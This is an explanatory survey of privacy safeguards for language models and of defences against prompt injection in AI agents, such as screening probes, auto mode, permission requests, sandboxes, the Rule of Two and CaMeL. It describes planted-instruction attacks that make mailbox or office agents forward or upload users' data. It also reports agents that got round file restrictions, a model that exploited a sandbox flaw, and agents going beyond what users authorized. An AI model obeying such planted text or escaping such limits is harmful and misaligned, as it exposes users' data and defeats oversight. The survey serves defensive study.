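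In a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many. Someone whose telephone number is on hundreds of web pages therefore gets little protection. Where records clearly belong to individuals, Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a person's data as one unit.

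Privacy is difficult to guarantee in email because a mailbox also contains other people's messages. A guarantee for the mailbox's owner would not automatically cover those people. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) tests differential privacy for 148 Enron employees, who had written about 80,000 emails. The researchers used only sent mail, because received and forwarded messages involve several authors.

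VaultGemma's privacy came with a large loss of quality. The table gives scores in percent on three of the tests that Google used.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Gemma 3 also has a newer design, so privacy does not explain the whole difference. Sinha and McKenna say VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Training also took a lot of computation for such a small model. It used 100,000 batches of about 518,000 sequences each, or 53 trillion tokens, which is about four passes through the data.

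No larger language model pretrained entirely with differential privacy seems to have appeared since. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page still presents the 1-billion-weight model, and *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026), a June 2026 talk, covers private fine-tuning instead. Private fine-tuning takes less computation, but it does not remove anything the model memorized in ordinary pretraining.

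### More privacy and more false statements

A privately trained model may make up more rare facts rather than say less about them. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked models to write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against the real articles. On science topics, 39.5% of claims by the privately trained VaultGemma were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2, which was released before any of these articles existed, scored 39.1%.

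Fine-tuning had a smaller effect. When the team trained GPT-J, an older model, on new articles about AI, 37.7% of its claims were correct without differential privacy and 31.6% with an ε of 8. The model scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so private training apparently taught it nothing useful about the articles. The noise added for privacy flattens the model's probabilities, which makes wrong continuations more likely.

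In another experiment, GPT-2 failed to learn invented facts at an ε of 13 or less, even after seeing each one 900 times. That threshold probably does not apply to pretraining on trillions of tokens, since VaultGemma learned some general knowledge at an ε of 2. Ramesh and colleagues did not test whether training a private model to abstain would reduce its false statements.

### Defences compared on the same records

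In their patient-record experiment, Zhao and colleagues compared differential privacy with several other defences, using the same data and models. They ranked the defences by how well each hid the invented drugs and how well the trained model predicted new medical records.

Ordinary fine-tuning gave the best predictions but leaked heavily. Differential privacy with an ε of 8 protected the drug names well, even when a record appeared 64 times. The formal guarantee is practically meaningless for that many copies, so measured protection can be much better than guaranteed. However, differential privacy produced a less capable model than most of the other methods. The Goldfish method skips about a quarter of the tokens when it calculates how to adjust the weights, so the model never trains on a complete passage. It preserved capability but gave poor protection.

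The best balance between capability and privacy came from having another language model rewrite each record before training, instructed to replace rare details with plausible fictional ones. Models trained this way were nearly as capable as those given ordinary fine-tuning and leaked much less. More capable rewriting models generally protected privacy better.

Rewriting has drawbacks that these rankings don't measure. One rewritten record replaces Mabsartinib with imatinib, a leukaemia drug, although the patient's only listed problems are high blood pressure and tooth decay. A model trained on many such records could learn false medical associations. Rewriting also provides no formal privacy guarantee, and a hospital that used a commercial model for the rewriting would have to send the original records to that model.

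### Unlearning and output filters

The surest way to delete personal data from a finished model is to train it again without that data, which can take months. Unlearning requires less computation because it adjusts the existing weights so that the model no longer produces the information.

A model trained to forget private information may still retain it. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) cites two 2025 papers on this problem. Shota Takashiro and colleagues found that models trained to forget on request still formed the right answer internally and suppressed it only in the last layer, which they called "pretending to forget". Pratiksha Thaker and colleagues showed that small changes to popular unlearning tests could bring back supposedly deleted information. A model that passes such a test may therefore still reveal an address when a user words the question differently.

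An output filter checks each answer and blocks text that looks like personal data or matches a known training passage, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged. It can stop accidental leaks with little effort, but Zhao and colleagues cite work by Daphne Ippolito's team showing that blocking exact copies can still leave information recoverable. A filter that looks for digits, for example, would miss a telephone number written out in words. It might also block a plumber's business number, which looks the same as a private one. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the filter.

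### Redacting or scrambling prompts

Users can also remove personal details before a prompt leaves their computer. Redaction software such as Microsoft's Presidio replaces the details it recognizes and usually leaves the rest of the text readable. It can miss details in unusual formats, such as a hospital's internal record numbers.

Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy*, avoid the need to recognize anything. Their software randomly changes characters throughout the prompt, and the remote model restores what it can. There are 94 possible characters, and each one stays the same with probability

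p = e^ε / (93 + e^ε)

With an ε of 5.5, p is about 72%, so a six-letter word has a 14% chance of staying intact. A model can often restore a common word from the rest of the sentence, but not an uncommon surname. The table gives results for medical records restored by GPT-4o mini.

| ε per character | Sensitive words restored | Other words restored |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.6% | 17.9% |
| 5.5 | 17.9% | 70.0% |
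| 6.5 | 64.0% | 89.2% |

At an ε of 5.5, summaries of the restored text were still about 80% similar to summaries of the originals, but nearly one sensitive word in five got through. The formal guarantee is also much weaker for words than for characters, because the ε values add up across letters. A six-letter word has an ε of 33, and e³³ is about 200 trillion. The protection therefore depends mainly on how hard the words are to guess. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that someone with a list of patients or employees could compare a scrambled name with the list.

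Scrambling can work for summaries but not for tasks that need exact details. The mailbox assistant, for example, cannot reply to a scrambled address. Some redaction systems solve this by keeping a list on the user's computer of which placeholder stands for which name, and putting the names back into the reply.

### Judging whether a disclosure is appropriate

An assistant often needs private information to do its job, so some filters are designed to check whether a particular recipient should have it. *NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) does this with a probe on the model's activations, trained to distinguish appropriate requests from attempts to obtain information the person asking should not have. If the probe's score is too high, the system refuses before the model replies.

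An attacker may spread an attempt to extract private information over many harmless-looking messages. For longer conversations, NeuroFilter therefore measures how the model's activations change with each message and adds up the changes in the direction associated with privacy violations. For simulated conversations about insurance, the table compares NeuroFilter with two filters that use separate language models.

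| Filter | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations disrupted | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroFilter | 0% | 0.05% | 0.06 milliseconds |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65% | 100% | 379 milliseconds |
| Agentic network firewall | 2.5% | 100% | 2.8 seconds |

NeuroFilter's reported false-alarm rate of 0.05% is probably a mistake, because the test included at most 40 harmless conversations and a single false alarm would make the rate at least 2.5%. The figure may be a fraction, which would make it 5%. NeuroFilter would still be far better than the other two, but the test was small and used scenarios like those it was trained on. Das and Fioretto also found that the relevant direction in the activations differs between settings, so a probe trained on insurance may not work for a mailbox. A company that uses a closed model over the internet can't install such a probe, because it has no access to the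 activations.

NeuroFilter also looks for improper requests rather than improper answers, so it is not designed to block a colleague's innocent question about Tuesday, even if the assistant's reply mentions the oncology clinic. A calendar tool that returned only "busy" would prevent this leak, but the assistant could not then book a taxi to the clinic.

### Limiting what the provider can see or keep

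If a model runs on the user's device, the provider never receives the conversation. But a phone or laptop can run only relatively small models, and companies may not want to put their best models on users' devices. Confidential computing is a compromise: a large model runs in a protected part of a server's hardware, designed so that even the operator cannot read the data there. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announces that Google's version can now also store an assistant's memories of a user. It describes the system's design but does not measure how well the system resists attacks.

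Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data and return an encrypted result, so users do not need to trust the hardware. Kun (2026), in *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption*, says that the overhead is falling quickly but is still "nontrivial". All three approaches protect data from the provider, but the assistant can still send it to the wrong person.

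Contract terms and account settings are much cheaper guardrails. *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google began offering OpenAI's models to some business customers through its cloud service and promised not to train models on their data. Such a promise should keep customers' emails out of future training data, but customers can do little to check that the provider keeps it. It also doesn't necessarily stop the provider from storing conversations.

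## Comparisons of tool use with and without guardrails

Many AI agents ask for permission before they act, but people who review these requests one at a time can miss most of the dangerous ones. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent, and one of its permission requests showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

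Human approval and automated checks make a bad action less likely, while other guardrails limit the harm it can do. Suppose a stranger sends an email instructing the mailbox assistant to forward the owner's messages. Training may lead the model to ignore this instruction, and a classifier may flag it, but both can fail. If the mail tool can only save drafts, the assistant still can't send the messages.

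### Training against planted instructions

Developers train models on simulated attacks and reward them for continuing with the user's task. This training must also preserve the models' ability to do legitimate work. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained GPT-Red, its automated attacker, through self-play, in which a model improves by competing against other models.

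GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. It failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks, which are planted in material that tools return. GPT-6 Astra, which had more of this training, failed on 0.21% of indirect attacks. The two models differ in other ways too, so the training may not explain the whole drop.

A more capable model is not always harder to hijack. Sol is the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, but it did slightly worse on indirect attacks than Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%). Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain many copies of the same attack. Defences generally look weaker when attackers adapt to them.

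### Screening what an agent reads and does

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that screens both the material coming in and the actions going out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works:

1. A probe scans each tool result before the agent reads it. If the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning.
2. When the agent proposes an action, software lets it through immediately if it only reads files or edits files within the project.
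3. For most other actions, a second model makes a quick yes-or-no decision and blocks the action if in doubt.
4. If the quick decision is to block, the second model reasons about the action and decides again.
5. If the answer is still to block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

Adding the second decision reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick decision alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for the full procedure. On 52 real cases where an agent went beyond what its user wanted, the quick decision alone missed 6.6%, compared with 17% for the full procedure. With so few cases, the full procedure's true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

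The checker, a second model, sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the checker to approve an action it should block. It also leaves out tool results, which might contain planted instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but misjudged what the user had authorized. In one case, the user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and that request did not clearly authorize overwriting the project's history. A checker for the mailbox assistant would have the same difficulty with a request to "sort out the invoices".

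Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 compares attack success rates with and without such screening. In the table, the added protection is the input probe, except in the browser test, which used all of auto mode. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in the coding and screen-control tests and 10 in the browser test.

| Task | Successful attempts, without | Successful attempts, with | Scenarios breached, without | Scenarios breached, with |
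|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Web browser | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

Against the stronger coding attacker, the probe stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but it protected only two more scenarios out of 40. It would make little difference to someone who can try 200 times, but would make the attack much harder for someone who gets one attempt or risks detection with each failure. Anthropic considers the test unrealistically favorable to the attacker, which had trained on the same 40 scenarios.

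No attacks succeeded in the browser test, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that attacks cannot succeed. Even if all 1,100 attempts were independent, this result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. Red teamers had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the attacks were not tailored to auto mode.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned, the security firm Trajectory Labs compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents in 72 scenarios, with 10 attempts at each. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time without OpenAI's automatic review and 5.83% with it. Attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time without auto mode and never with it. The Claude models therefore owed most of their resistance to training, while Sol depended much more on the added check. The attacks targeted Opus 4.7, and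 OpenAI has since updated its review system.

### When one guardrail weakens another

Fable 5.1 also has a classifier that blocks dangerous cybersecurity requests. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and all the successful attacks came through its responses. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. Judging by these figures, Opus 4.8 followed the planted instructions nearly nine times out of ten.

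The guardrail against helping hackers therefore made users more vulnerable to a different attack. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the two models, because the attacks that triggered the cybersecurity classifier may also have been the most effective. On Gray Swan's broader set of attacks, the models were about equally vulnerable, with 0.06% of attempts succeeding against the fallback model and 0.07% against Fable 5.1.

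Harmless text can also mislead a screening model. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) gave five screening models 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five retrieved Wikipedia passages. Adding the passages changed the models' verdicts on an average of 10.9% of requests, ranging from about 3% for the least affected model to 24% for Llama Guard 4. Of these changes, 72% were from right to wrong. When the models judged answers instead of requests, 8.4% of verdicts changed, and 64% of a hand-checked sample of those changes were for the worse.

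Adding a single passage changed many of the screening models' verdicts. Having the models reason more or warning them about the extra text helped only slightly. The models screen for harmful requests and answers rather than planted instructions, so the percentages may not apply to probes like Anthropic's. But a company that tests a screening model on isolated messages may get less protection than it expects when it uses the model on messages surrounded by retrieved emails.

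### Asking the user

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests; it previously reported 93%. Most of these requests may be safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. An experiment with a planted dangerous command is better evidence. Testers refused the command about 17% of the time early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's performance did not decline.

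The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they had less to lose and may have paid less attention than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was promoting the automated check as a replacement for manual approval. Still, the gap is very large, since the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the check allowed. The check let through 116 dangerous commands in all.

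Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. But when the agent asked users to approve a whole plan, they rejected it 39% of the time. People may therefore oversee an agent better when it asks about a few important decisions instead of every small step.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, replacing most permission requests. It still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. That supports the change, but users chose their own mode, so differences in their work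 could explain part of the gap.

OpenAI gives its agents a written confirmation policy, which lists actions that need the user's approval, such as purchases and some messages. The table shows how this policy changed the rates of harmful outcomes in OpenAI's deliberately difficult workplace tests.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without | GPT-5.6 Sol, with | GPT-6 Astra, without | GPT-6 Astra, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
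| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate, but Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it. For Astra, the policy helped mainly with transactions and did not reduce data leaks, possibly because a payment is easy to recognize as needing approval, whereas an agent that has picked the wrong Anna may not detect the mistake and so may not request approval. Such a policy also works only if the model follows it and the user reads the approval request.

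### Limiting permissions and damage

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. For example, a mailbox assistant confirming a delivery needs to read the supplier's messages and reply to that supplier, but it doesn't need to read ten years of mail or write to anyone else. These limits also reduce the harm from ordinary mistakes, which a search for planted instructions would miss.

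Such limits have to cover every route to the protected data. Willison describes how Google's coding tool Antigravity stopped its agent from opening certain private files with the usual file tools, but the agent worked out that it could read them with a general-purpose command. If the operating system had denied the agent access to the files, that command would have failed too.

A sandbox can restrict which websites an agent contacts as well as which files it reaches. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, could contact only approved sites, but these included Anthropic's service for developers. In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor showed that a planted instruction could make the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's account on that service. The sandbox worked as configured, but the list of approved sites was too broad.

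Sandboxes also take effort to maintain. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs its own configuration and that tasks requiring network access break the isolation. Sandbox software can also have flaws. During outside testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, the model used a flaw in the sandbox software to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

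Backups and reversible actions limit the damage from a mistake. Auto mode allows edits within a project without a check partly because the user can review them in version control, software that records each change. An email assistant could move messages to a trash folder instead of deleting them, and hold outgoing mail for ten minutes so the owner could cancel it. A backup helps only if the agent can't delete it too. It can restore lost data, as in the Replit case, but it can't make a leaked message private again.

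Willison recommends giving coding agents credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits. If an attacker steals the credentials, the account's permissions limit the loss, regardless of what the model did.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison would not let an agent combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta."

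The mailbox assistant has all of them, and each is useful to its owner:

- **Private data.** A separate assistant could answer strangers' enquiries without access to the rest of the mailbox. It couldn't leak the oncology appointment, but it also couldn't check whether the owner was free on Tuesday.
- **Untrusted content.** The assistant could read only messages from known contacts. It would miss new customers, and an attacker could still reach it through a contact's hacked account or a forwarded message.
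- **A way to send data out.** The assistant could write drafts for the owner to send. The mail program would also have to block remote images and other web requests that could carry data, as the EchoLeak attack showed.

Even a message to an agent's own user can leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its user without approval. In May 2026 Willison described a demonstration in which such a message contained an external image, so opening it could send data to an attacker.

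Meta proposed a broader version, the "Agents Rule of Two", in October 2025. In any one session, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should not work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or another reliable check must validate them.

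Meta's Rule of Two also covers attacks other than data theft. Suppose a planted email tells the assistant to delete every message from the owner's bank. No data leaves the mailbox, so removing the assistant's ability to send data out would not prevent the deletion. Under the rule, deletion counts as a change, and an assistant that reads both strangers' emails and private mail would not be allowed to delete messages unsupervised.

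One way to follow the rule is for the assistant to read the mail and write a draft in one session, then send the draft in another. But the draft may contain text that an attacker influenced, so an agent that reads and interprets it before sending is still handling untrusted input. Ordinary software that sends exactly what the owner approved would be safer.

The rule is best understood as a limit on the worst combinations of access rather than a guarantee of safety. Its main exception, human approval, depends on how closely the person pays attention. An agent with just two of the properties can still do harm. For example, without any private data, it could follow a malicious web page's instruction to post abuse from its owner's account.

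### CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented CaMeL in 2025. The system lets an agent use private data, untrusted content and outgoing messages together by controlling how data moves between them. For example, the mailbox owner might ask the agent, "Find the delivery date in the supplier's latest email and send it to Anna in accounts."

1. A "privileged" model reads the owner's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program that finds the supplier's latest message, extracts a date, looks up Anna's address and sends her the date.
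2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program. The email's text can't add a step to it.
3. To extract the date, the program calls a second, "quarantined" model. This model reads the email but has no tools. If the email tells it to forward the owner's messages, it has no means of doing so.
4. The interpreter attaches labels to each piece of data, recording where it came from and who may read it. The date keeps a label showing that it came from the supplier's email.
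5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against security rules. One rule might let the program send data only to people who already have permission to read it. If a call breaks a rule, the interpreter blocks it or asks the owner.

The rule might require the owner's approval because Anna never received the supplier's email. A looser rule could allow any delivery date to go to colleagues. The protection depends on somebody writing rules that fit the work.

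CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's simulated workplace tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection. The first version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL, so later improvements closed much of the gap. On a typical task, CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent.

The guarantee covers the program's steps and the flow of data, but not whether the content is true. A planted instruction could make the quarantined model write a misleading summary or return the wrong date, which the program would then send to Anna. Some information can also escape indirectly, for example if the number of times a program contacts a website depends on a private value. If the interpreter requires approval too often, the owner may stop reading the requests.

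CaMeL is also poorly suited to requests like "deal with whatever Anna needs". Its privileged model can't write a complete plan without reading Anna's email, and reading the email would expose that model to any instructions an attacker had planted there.

Later systems apply similar ideas elsewhere. Microsoft's FIDES, also from 2025, labels data as an agent works and uses fixed rules to decide which actions that data may influence. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Hanna Foerster et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Before it sees the screen, the planner writes a program with branches for different situations. The system kept up to 57% of leading models' performance, losing much more than CaMeL did on AgentDojo. An attacker can't add a new action but may still disguise a button so that the program takes the wrong branch.

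### Whether better models will be enough

Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" when it released Claude Opus 4.5, but said it was aiming for agents that could do valuable work without significant risk from such attacks. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Willison wants guarantees that do not depend on the model's judgement.

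Recent progress supports some of Anthropic's optimism. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards and 1.4% with the newest ones. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that when Opus 4.6 performed tasks that involved controlling a screen, an attacker succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios. Anthropic's September test also had 14 scenarios, and an attacker breached only 2 of them against Fable 5.1. The attacker may have changed between the tests, but a drop from 11 to 2 suggests substantial improvement.

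In February, every attack on Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed, even without safeguards. By September, Gray Swan's stronger attacker succeeded in at least 36 of 40 coding scenarios against each of the four newer Claude models tested without the input probe. This shows that the February result revealed little about attacks nobody had tried yet. It doesn't show that Claude became weaker, because the models and scenarios differ.

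Even a broader test can change quickly. The Decoder reported in July that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 2.0% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark. In September, after the benchmark gained more scenarios and attacks, Anthropic reported a rate of 4.8% for the same model. Fable 5.1 had lower rates of 1.0% over 15 attempts and 0.1% for a single attempt.

An attacker can send the same email to 100,000 inboxes. If every inbox had an assistant with a 0.1% failure rate, about 100 assistants would follow the email's instruction, even though that rate would be excellent for many kinds of software error. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked against several models, so an average attack would probably succeed less often, though one designed for a particular assistant could succeed more often.

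An article in The Economist proposed that AI developers work like Victorian engineers, who built in extra strength to allow for unreliable iron. Willison objects that "99% is a failing grade" in security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. The load on a bridge isn't aimed at its weak points. His argument is strongest for theft of private data, where one success can do permanent harm and a rule outside the model can block the route by which the data would leave.

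A fixed rule can't settle some questions, such as whether Anna really wants the invoice paid today. If an attacker takes over Anna's account and asks for the invoice in an ordinary message, the rule won't block the request because the address is already approved. Only the assistant or its owner can then notice that something is wrong.
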